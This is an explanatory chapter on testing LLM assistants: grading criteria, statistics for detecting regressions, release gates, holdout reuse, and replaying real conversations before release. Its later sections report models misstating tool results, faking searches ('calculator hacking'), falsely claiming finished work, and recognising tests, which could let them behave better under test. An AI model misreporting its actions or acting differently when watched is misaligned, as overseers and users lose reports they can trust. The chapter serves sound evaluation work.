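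The study also compared EvalGen with an earlier tool that chose its criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the earlier tool's nine checks caught 49%. Human choice of criteria seems to have helped, but each set also rejected 39% of the good outputs, far too many for a test that can block a release. On a second task, with medical transcripts, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs.

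The nine people had up to 40 minutes and were working on someone else's product, so their criteria may have changed more than an expert's would. A criterion based on a fixed rule, such as the shop's return limit, will drift less than a subjective one, such as whether a reply is "patronising". But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would eliminate the drift completely, because people adapted their standards to the outputs they happened to see.

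So the shop's first batch of labels is mainly for working out the criterion. Customer service should write the criterion down, grade that batch again, and only then label the answers used to measure the judge. If the criterion changes later, the old TPR and TNR no longer apply.

### Deriving the criteria from comments

Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLibra*, let people write ordinary comments about what an agent did and had models turn the comments into criteria. The method has four steps:

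1. A model splits each comment into separate points and links each one to something the agent did. For a shopping task, it tied "the agent did not choose iPhone 14/15" to the moment when the agent picked "iPhone 16 Pro" from a menu.
2. A second model groups similar points into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
3. An LLM judge marks every run as good, bad or not applicable on each criterion.
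4. Another model compares these marks with the original comments. Coverage is the share of people's points that the judge's marks match. Redundancy is the share of the judge's marks that nobody had commented on.

The program tries sets of criteria of different sizes and, among those within a point of the best coverage, keeps the least redundant one. Six to ten criteria were usually enough. With about 80 commented runs for each kind of task, coverage ranged from 60% for agents in social role-play to 88% for agents that browse the web. It was less than five points lower on comments the program hadn't used. Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour cut coverage by up to 30%.

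Human reviewers accepted 95% of the links between comments and behaviour, 92% of the judge's marks and 90% of the final matches in the samples they checked. Nobody checked the grouping step directly. The 92% also doesn't separate the judge's mistakes on good runs from those on bad ones.

The researchers then used the criteria to improve agents. In the puzzle game Baba Is AI, two of them rewrote the prompt over three rounds, using 18 runs per round and looking only at the criteria. The success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7% according to one of the paper's tables, or from 25% to 55% according to its text. The comments came from only 6 of the 40 puzzles. On a web-browsing benchmark, training a model on the runs that scored best on the criteria raised success from 34.8% to 39.7%, while training on runs selected by an overall judgment of task success brought no significant gain. The experiment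 had no comparison group of engineers who simply read the same runs and fixed the problems they saw.

The shop would need to use the method with care. For all but one dataset, five of the researchers wrote the comments themselves, with instructions to be specific, whereas customers often write only "bad answer". Redundancy also counts against a criterion if nobody commented on the behaviour it detects. Most of the shop's failures were in conversations that nobody had flagged, so criteria tuned to customers' comments might miss faults that customers don't notice. The engineer would have to add criteria for those from error analysis.

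### How a strict grader hid a good score

Grading code gives the same verdict every time, even when that verdict is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after changes to both the grading and the scaffold, which is the software around the model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* separates the two effects. Replacing the benchmark maintainers' own scaffold with Claude Code raised the score to 78% under the old grading, and fixing the grading added the other 17 points. The scaffold therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain, and a team that blamed only the model or only the grader would have missed most of the problem.

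The maintainers had run each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When the three results were identical, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers over tiny rounding differences. The maintainers reread Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and marked all of them correct. They removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online.

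These faults drew little attention when the best agents scored about 20%. If a grader catches every bad answer but rejects 5% of the good ones, nearly half of its rejections are mistakes once 95% of the answers are good. As the shop's assistant improves, the engineer should expect more of the remaining failures to be grading mistakes, and should read those failures before trying to fix the assistant.

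The manual correction also makes scores harder to compare, because the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a corrected score only for Opus 4.5. The next entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold, scores 62% under automatic grading, and some of its failures may also be grading errors.

Graders sometimes pass wrong answers, and an engineer who rereads only the failures will miss these mistakes. Any corrections can then only raise the score. The customer service benchmark τ-bench, for example, once counted empty responses as successes. The engineer should therefore also read a sample of the passes each time, including some from cases where the correct outcome is to change nothing.

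## When does a falling score mean that something broke?

Suppose the shop's suite has grown to 200 cases. The current version of the assistant passes 180 of them, and a new version with a rewritten prompt passes 170. The rewrite may have broken something, or the drop may be due to chance.

### How many times to run each case

Anthropic calls the probability that all *k* runs succeed pass^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds pass@k. For an assistant with a 75% pass rate, three runs give a pass^k of 42% and a pass@k of 98%. Pass@k suits a tool that writes three drafts for a person to choose from. The shop should use pass^k because each of its customers needs a right answer.

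The 42% applies to a single case. If every case in a 200-case suite passes three times out of four, about 42% of the cases will pass all three runs. If 150 cases always pass and the other 50 always fail, 75% will pass all three. One run per case gives a score of about 75% in both suites, but the 50 consistent failures are much easier to investigate than intermittent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make results look steadier, unless the product also runs at zero. If the assistant gives the right answer 60% of the time at its normal setting, it may do so nearly every time at zero, and the test then hides a fault that affects 40% of customers. Similarly, a case that normally passes 40% of the time may fail nearly every time. The suite's average therefore depends more on which cases it includes. In Miller's example with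 true-or-false questions, the variance between cases triples.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that it takes about 100 runs to detect a 10-point drop in one case's pass rate. For 50 cases that is 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent at $5 to $15 a run. The runs in the paper's own experiments cost about three cents each, so the total cost depends mostly on the agent.

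A sequential test often needs fewer runs, because the engineer checks the evidence after each one and can stop early. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the refund case's pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. The engineer tracks the ratio of how likely the results so far would be at 80% to how likely they would be at 90%. The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. If it reaches 18, the engineer stops and reports a fall. If it drops to about 0.105, the engineer stops and reports no fall. These limits come from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real fall (0.9/0.05 and 0.1/0.95). From the start of the test, five failures in a row are enough to report a fall, and 20 passes in a row are enough to report no fall.

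Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%. Bhardwaj also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to the usual pass and fail, to cover cases where the budget runs out before the ratio reaches either limit.

### How small a fall can a suite show?

If the assistant fails 5% of refund questions, it still has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 test cases (0.95⁶⁰). So passing all 60 rules out failure rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

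Falls are harder to measure than clean results, because both versions' scores are uncertain. If the engineer treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the number of cases for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new pass rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real fall (the test's power). For a fall from 90% to 87%, this gives 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,800 cases.

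| Fall in the pass rate | Cases needed for each version |
| --- | --- |
| 90% to 70% | 60 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,800 |

Commey gives a rule of thumb of 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference. By this formula, that is enough only if the old version passes more than about 92% of its cases. If it passes 80%, the team would need about 1,100 cases per version.

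### Comparing the same cases

The shop runs both versions on the same 200 cases, so it can do better than compare two totals:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version passes | 166 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 16 |

McNemar's test uses only the 18 cases whose results changed, because the 182 unchanged cases don't show which version is better. If the new prompt made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4 would then be about 3%, so the fall is significant at the usual 5% level.

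If the engineer compares only the totals, 180 and 170, as if they came from different sets of cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so the fall looks like noise. The paired test is more sensitive because some cases are hard for both versions and others are easy for both, and an unpaired test counts that variation in difficulty as uncertainty.

Repeated runs let a paired comparison detect even smaller differences, up to a point. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that one run per question can detect differences of 13.2 points or more, with 80% power. Ten runs per question lower this minimum to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Past that point, the shop gains more from adding cases than from repeating runs.

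The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If ten of the 14 new failures are variants of the same refund complaint, the comparison is closer to five new failures against four repairs, and that difference could easily be chance. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the margin of error on a reading test in which many questions share a passage.

A significant result also doesn't show which of the 14 failures are real regressions and which happened by chance. The engineer can run all 18 changed cases five more times on both versions, then read those that still differ. Rerunning only the 14 failures and accepting any that now pass would bias the comparison toward the new version, because some of its four new passes may also have happened by chance.

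Many individual results can change even when the total score hardly moves, and a team that sees only the totals will miss those changes. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models and counted how many test questions each rewrite fixed and how many it broke. On a set of 49 questions about hearsay in US law, each model's score changed by one question, but 17 results changed for one model and 13 for the other. In five of nine comparisons, the number of changed results was at least five times the net change. Some of these results would probably have changed without a new prompt, since outputs vary even at temperature zero.

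### Which cases should block a release?

The simplest release gate blocks a version if any case fails. With 200 cases that each pass 99% of the time, an unchanged assistant has a 13% chance of passing them all, so the gate would block most harmless releases and engineers would soon learn to ignore it. A gate on the average score, however, lets a serious fault through if enough minor cases improve.

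Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, illustrates this with an assistant that approves product reviews. A new prompt raises its score on 200 cases from 91.0% to 93.5%, but it now publishes three reviews that contain customers' personal data. Song made up the numbers to show how this can happen, so they say nothing about how often it does. The remedy is to set a separate rule for each group of cases. Song requires safety cases to pass every one of three to five runs, and asks for a lower rate, such as 95%, on ordinary quality. At the shop, the rules might look like this:

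| Cases | Example | What blocks the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm | Refunding someone without checking their identity | One failure in five runs |
| Regression suite | The 45-day refund | A repaired complaint that fails most runs again, or a significant fall in the paired comparison |
| Capability suite | Changing a delivery address | Nothing, though the team reports the score |

A system can pass the strict rule for serious harm and still fail sometimes. If 20 serious-harm cases pass five runs each, the shop has 100 clean runs. Even if those runs were all independent, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and they are weaker evidence than that because they repeat the same 20 situations. That's one reason to check identity in ordinary program code, which can refuse the refund whatever the model writes.

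The whole suite does not have to run on every edit. Song suggests a quick run of 5% to 15% of the cases: all the safety cases, all the cases for the rule that the edit affects, previously repaired faults, and a sample of ordinary questions. The full suite runs before every release, and Song counts a change of model as a release.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for an assistant that answers marketing questions inside a company. The gate measured task success, memory of earlier messages, speed, safety, and whether answers that needed a source cited one. Versions that met every threshold went ahead, those that narrowly missed one went to a person for review, and those that scored below 70% of any threshold were rejected.

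Over four weeks and 38 test runs, the gate rejected two versions and passed the other 36. Both rejected versions scored 100% for task success, but only half of the answers that needed a source had one, against a threshold of 80%. A gate on task success alone would have released them. The study is weaker evidence that the gate catches bad releases in general, because the two rejections were the first two runs, nobody independently checked how bad those versions were, and the product had no customers yet.

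Maiorano's safety rule is also looser than its 95% threshold suggests. It rejects a version outright only below 66.5%, and all but two of the accepted versions failed at least some safety tests.

A team can test its gate by breaking the product on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with systems that sort support tickets. Removing the main safety instructions from the prompt lowered compliance with policy by more than 90 points on each of two sets of 60 tickets, and the gate blocked the release. The gate also blocked a subtler change that lowered compliance by two points on one set, or about one ticket in 60. A gate that reacts to one ticket will often block versions in which nothing is wrong. The shop could test its own gate by putting last year's returns page back into the search results.

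### When the suite changes instead of the assistant

Anthropic says a case "graduates" when it moves from the capability suite to the regression suite. A sensible rule is to move a case after it has passed every run on several versions in a row. Once a system passes every case in a capability suite, the suite can still detect regressions but can't measure improvement. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-step coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. It then built new tests.

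Moving cases out of a suite can change its score even when the assistant stays the same. Suppose the assistant passes 30 of the 40 cases in the capability suite. If the team moves out 25 cases that the assistant passes reliably, the assistant passes 5 of the remaining 15, and the score drops from 75% to 33%.

Adding cases has a similar effect. Maiorano's suite grew from 59 to 133 cases while the task success rate drifted down slightly, which Maiorano attributes to the harder new cases. That may be right, but the totals don't show whether the assistant also got worse on old cases. The team can check by comparing scores on the shared cases, as after a deletion, or by running the old version on the new suite.

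Some cases become stale. If the shop stops selling gift wrapping, a test that expects the assistant to offer it will fail even though nothing broke. The refund test would stay valid after a change to the returns limit, because its clock and documents are frozen. It becomes stale only if someone writes the new limit into the prompt, because the prompt would then contradict the frozen documents.

Song lets a team retire a case after a review but never drop a failing one to get a version released. Keeping every case slows testing, since each extra case added about six seconds to Maiorano's test runs. Commey recommends checking reference answers periodically, because a correct answer can become wrong when the facts change.

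### Keeping tests out of prompts and training data

A test case is a poor measure of a model that has already seen the answer. Commey recommends private test sets because cases on the public web may end up in a model's training data. An engineer can also leak a case by pasting it into a provider's chatbot and rating the answer. To check for leaks, a team can reword some cases and see if the score drops, or ask the model to recite the originals.

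Leaks through the prompt are more likely. An engineer who wants to fix the refund fault might add the customer's question and the right reply to the prompt as an example. The test then passes because the assistant copies the reply. In an experiment by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy was 95.3% when the program that rewrote the prompts could see the test questions and 73.4% when it couldn't.

When engineers split cases into a tuning set and a held-out set, cases from the same complaint have to stay together. If the 45-day refund is in the tuning set and its 31-day variant is held out, a prompt that fits the first will probably pass the second too.

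### Tuning against the same suite

Scores can rise without any real improvement even when no answers leak. Suppose an engineer tries ten prompts on 24 cases, and all ten are equally good, with a true pass rate of 80%. By luck alone, the best will score about 92% on average, then fall back to about 80% on new cases. With 200 cases, the best of the ten would score only about 84%.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. A program rewrote the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations, and chose the best of seven versions by their scores on 24 tasks. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on those tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about other topics.

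Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of answers to the questions the program had learned from, but the list didn't raise the score even on those questions, so memorising doesn't seem to explain the gap. Lumer and colleagues attribute it to choosing the winning prompt using a small number of tasks and a noisy LLM judge. The gain on new topics was still real, and it appeared again when they repeated the process twice with different random choices.

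Other studies differ on how well prompt scores carry over to new cases. Mitra and Mahmud's rewritten prompts gained 7.9 points on average on the cases used to choose them and 5.2 on new ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts both got 16 of 24 development cases right, but their scores differed by more than eight points on 120 other cases. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) chose prompts by their scores on the training cases and found no systematic overfitting on new ones. It used public benchmarks with plenty of labelled data, which a team with a few dozen complaints doesn't have.

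The usual protection is a holdout, a set of cases that nobody tunes on. But each time engineers check a version against the holdout and react to the score, they learn a little about it, and after enough checks they are tuning on it too. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way to reuse a holdout many times. The analyst works freely on the training data but can test findings on the holdout only through a program that checks whether they hold there. The program's answers are short, so they reveal little about the individual cases.

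*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applied a similar idea to machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit entries to a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so a team learns nothing from small lucky gains.

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" describes an attack on ordinary leaderboards. A team submits many sets of random answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions and keeps the sets that get more than half right. It then combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so the majority matches them noticeably more often. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the combined entry got a strongly inflated score on the ordinary leaderboard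 but did no better than guessing on 8,000 other answers. The Ladder's score stayed close to the true one.

Real teams are less likely to game the scoreboard. In a photo-rating contest with 1,785 entries, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting on the ordinary scoreboard. They suggest that people who use a holdout only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are already doing much the same thing as the Ladder.

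For a product team, the Ladder's weakness is that it needs a large suite. Its guaranteed error grows with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of versions tried and *n* the number of cases. With 50 versions and 200 cases, that is about 0.36, or 36 points, before multiplying by a constant that the formula omits, so the guarantee is almost useless. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also describes an attack that makes the Ladder overfit severely when the sample is small.

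The shop can still apply the principle. Engineers tune on 120 cases, and a script runs the other 80 only before a release and outputs "better", "worse" or "no clear change". If an engineer opens one of the 80 to study a failure, that case joins the tuning set and a new complaint replaces it. The shop can keep replacing cases because it gets new complaints every week, whereas competition organisers have a fixed supply of hidden answers.

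### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's account of its programming assistant's bad spring shows how these problems combine. For about six weeks, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Dates | Why testing didn't stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, and the team accepted them in return for speed |
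| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of internal tests showed no fall |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because high effort sometimes made the model think so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could raise it again, but most kept the new setting even after Anthropic made the choice more visible. The company reversed the decision when users said they preferred better answers to faster ones. A larger suite would not have helped, because the tests had already measured the loss and the team had misjudged how much users would mind it.

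The second change was meant to make resuming a session after a break cheaper by clearing the model's old reasoning once. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working but forgot why it had made its earlier choices, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also kept the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

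Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed the bug. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Running the same tests more times could not have found the bug, because they didn't include a session that had sat idle.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. The shop could miss a bug for a similar reason. It normally gets about 1,000 flagged conversations a month, give or take about 60 by chance. Suppose a bug affects the 2% of conversations that customers resume after a break, and leads to 60 extra flags. The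 monthly total of 1,060 looks ordinary. But those 2,000 conversations would normally produce 20 flags and now produce 80, far more than chance would explain. The team will see the increase only if it counts flags separately for resumed conversations.

The 3% drop that led Anthropic to withdraw the prompt line came from one evaluation in a broader set, and the company doesn't say how many cases that evaluation had. The same drop on two models makes luck less likely, but a team that looks at many evaluations will see some scores fall by chance. With 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Withdrawing the line was still sensible, because it had little downside and users were complaining.

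The company now runs a broad suite of tests for every model whenever the system prompt changes, and continues to test prompt lines by removing them. More of its staff will use the exact public version. Any change that might make the model less capable will get a longer trial period, a wider set of tests and a gradual release. The broad suite addresses the problem with the prompt line, while the longer trial and staff use of the public version give a bug like the one in idle sessions more chances to appear before it reaches everyone.

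InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that some users said Anthropic's first response had implied that nothing was wrong. One user reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic identified. The logs of ordinary sessions therefore showed a measurable change in behaviour when Anthropic's own tests could not reproduce the complaints.

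## Do the tests predict what users will meet?

The pass rate of a test suite built from complaints does not reliably show how often customers get bad answers. It can also mislead a team that only wants to compare two versions.

Suppose the shop's assistant fails in 2.3% of conversations, as the engineer estimated earlier. The team builds a test suite from 100 of those failures and tries a new model that also fails in 2.3% of conversations, but in different ones. The old model scores 0 out of 100 and the new one about 98, yet customers get as many bad answers as before. Once the team fixes the old version to pass all 100 cases, the suite favors the old version instead, because a new model can at best tie.

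OpenAI tests its models on a suite of this kind, made of real prompts that earlier models handled badly. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the suite's prompts in that category and in about 14 of every 100,000 real replies. For sexual content, the rates were 6.7% and about 110 in 100,000. Violence had the higher error rate on the suite, but disallowed sexual content was about eight times as common as disallowed violent content in real use. The suite's rate was about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and 60 times for sexual content, so no fixed factor converts one into the other.

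### Replaying real conversations before release

The replay experiment by Williams and colleagues, which they call Deployment Simulation, avoids this problem by using ordinary conversations instead of past failures. It works like this:

1. Sample. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep the history. Save everything up to and including that message, and remove the old reply and whatever followed.
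3. Regenerate. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Audit. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
5. Grade. Have an LLM judge check every reply for each tracked behaviour, using a fixed prompt. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
6. Compare. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and see how close the forecast was.

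The study tracked 20 behaviours, such as hateful content and false claims about tool results, in the 1.3 million filtered ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier. The conversations were with four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For each release after the first, the researchers used conversations with the previous model to forecast how the new one would behave.

They then compared the simulation's forecasts with results from the suite of difficult prompts, which covers nine of the behaviours. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the suite in 7 (54%).

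Three of the suite's six misses concern extremist content. None of the models failed any of those prompts, so the suite's score stayed at zero while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the suite in 7 of 10. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the suite in 16. The simulation was still better, but by less than the headline figures suggest, and much of its advantage came from the suite's extremist content prompts having become too easy.

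The simulation also estimates how often behaviours will occur, which a suite of past failures can't do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so any method that knows which are common will score well.

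Another advantage of real conversations is that models don't easily recognise them as tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it does with customers. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

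### Where the forecasts went wrong

Before they looked at how GPT-5.4 behaved after release, the researchers registered a prediction that their simulation would forecast how common each behaviour was better than assuming no change from the previous model. The data didn't support this prediction. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66).

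These are five of the 20, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

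The simulation beat the simple guess on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The researchers could sort the behaviours into these groups only after release, so a team deciding whether to release doesn't yet know which forecasts to trust over last month's rate.

The worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that this would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The audit step did better. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of that model's simulated replies would have found it before release. This is limited evidence that audits catch new faults, because calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers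 knew of in that period.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations a second time. Because the messages were the same, any remaining gap had to come from how the replay ran the model. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product. They have since addressed this, so the published errors describe the older set-up.

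The shop would face the same problem if its live assistant searched an index that staff update every day while the replay searched last month's copy. The forecast would then be for a product that no customer uses. The shop can check its replay as the researchers did, by running the current version on recent conversations and comparing the failure rate with the known rate from live use.

Judges introduce a second source of error, which this study can't detect. Williams and colleagues used the same judges for the forecasts and for the real rates, so if a judge wrongly flags a harmless kind of reply, it does so both times and the two figures still agree. The study therefore shows how well forecasts match later measurements, but not how accurate the judges are. Judge errors matter most when failures are rare. At the shop, a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good answers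 would report a failure rate of about 7%, three times the real one.

Replay also misses very rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and keeps using adversarial tests to look for them. A shop with a smaller sample can measure only much more common behaviours. It would need about 2,000 conversations for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that its failure rate had halved from 2.3%.

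### Can old public conversations stand in?

Outside auditors and teams that haven't launched their product have no conversations to replay. In the companion study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried public chat data as a substitute. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply, and compared the results with rates from real use.

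The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Williams and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three of the models and found an average error of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of cases, tests with WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the real rate, so old conversations can reveal a quirk that no model had when people wrote them.

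WildChat did much worse on behaviour typical of agents. Sheahan and Carroll linked six behaviours to using tools or carrying out longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That seems inconsistent with the study's average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, since six of the eight belong to this group. A few extreme errors or a different way of averaging might explain the difference. The exact multiple is therefore doubtful, but WildChat is plausibly weaker on these behaviours, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages and few resembled work done with tools.

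The shop's assistant looks up orders and issues refunds, so WildChat would be a poor guide to its faults. Before launch, the shop would do better to have staff or a small group of customers use the assistant and replay those conversations. WildChat is more useful to an outside auditor of a general chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat lost only a little accuracy when the judge couldn't see the model's private reasoning, which auditors normally can't see either.

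### What an A/B test adds, and what it costs

Deployment Simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the customer understood the answer, came back the next day or disputed the refund. An A/B test measures these directly.

It also measures the whole product, so it catches effects that a test of the model's output alone would miss. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft replaced the models that suggest edits while a programmer types. Users dismissed 12% more suggestions than before with the new model alone, but 10% fewer than before when Microsoft also changed how the editor displays suggestions. In another test, the model stayed the same, and dismissals fell by 22% when the editor stopped showing ignored suggestions again in another form.

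Microsoft ran A/B tests on 24 candidate versions before settling on the final two. The reported experiments each lasted 5 to 14 days. The team stopped four early, mostly because the new version was clearly worse, but by then some users had already used it.

Even at this scale, many results were unclear. When one experiment removed a short delay, the change in dismissals could have been anything from an 11% fall to a 40% rise. The 10% improvement was only just significant (*p* = 0.045), and because it was one of 12 measures, it is not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

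Small effects take very large tests to detect. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that shows members a written reason for each title it recommends. It reports that a five-week test with tens of millions of members found 0.2% more viewing of unfamiliar titles and 0.3% more sessions in which someone found something to watch. The explanations had already passed the service's LLM judge, but a good score showed only that they were well written, so the service still had to test whether members benefited from them.

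Suppose 2% of the shop's conversations lead to a refund dispute and the new version would cut this to 1.5%. If a tenth of customers get the new version, the shop needs about 53,000 conversations, or about 16 days of traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of them get it, the test takes about a week, but customers have about 11,000 conversations with the new version instead of 5,300, so more of them are affected if it turns out to be worse. Either way, the shop has to wait for late complaints, such as the refund customer's, which came nine days after the conversation.

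An A/B test can also miss a fault, or favour a bad version, if it measures the wrong thing. Copilot's new model sometimes wrote the correct code a few lines from where it belonged. Neither the A/B tests nor the offline benchmarks detected this, and Microsoft found it when staff used the product. A test that measures only user satisfaction can favour a version that flatters users.

### Do offline scores and A/B results agree?

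If offline scores reliably predicted A/B results, teams could skip many of the A/B tests. Few companies have published comparisons of the two, and the findings are mixed.

The Copilot report has the most detailed comparison, covering 20 A/B tests. Gong and colleagues compared online results with several offline benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the versions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

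| Offline benchmark | Online measure | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 cases based on failures found in internal testing | Suggestions accepted | 0.07 |
| Recorded sessions replayed, judged on whether users would accept or reject the suggestion | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 and −0.45 |
| Common editing scenarios and known bad suggestions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 and 0.60 |

The two consecutive figures come from different stages of the project. Versions that scored better on the replayed sessions had fewer dismissals, but those that scored better on the editing scenarios had more, perhaps because that benchmark favoured versions that made more suggestions of every kind.

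The 19 past failures predicted almost nothing, but this doesn't show that they were useless. The team had already used them to discard weak versions, so the nine that reached an A/B test had nearly the same scores, which left little variation to predict from. Gong and colleagues value the suite as a quick screen for known faults. None of the correlations is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and each stage has at most ten tests, so the table can suggest ideas but can't reliably rank the methods.

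The bank Nubank reports closer agreement between offline tests and customer satisfaction. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) followed successive versions of an assistant that answers questions about card deliveries. The two best versions cut the failure rate on offline tests by 20 to 25 percentage points, and their satisfaction score rose by 37 points over the original. Another version barely improved offline and brought almost no gain with customers.

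The evidence does not fully support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that offline improvement reliably predicts online gains. The original assistant could only search help pages and transfer customers to a person, while later versions could track a card and order a replacement. Adding abilities like these would raise both offline and online scores even if the tests were poor at telling similar versions apart, which is what a team usually needs them to do. Gupta's team also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows how those would have done with customers.

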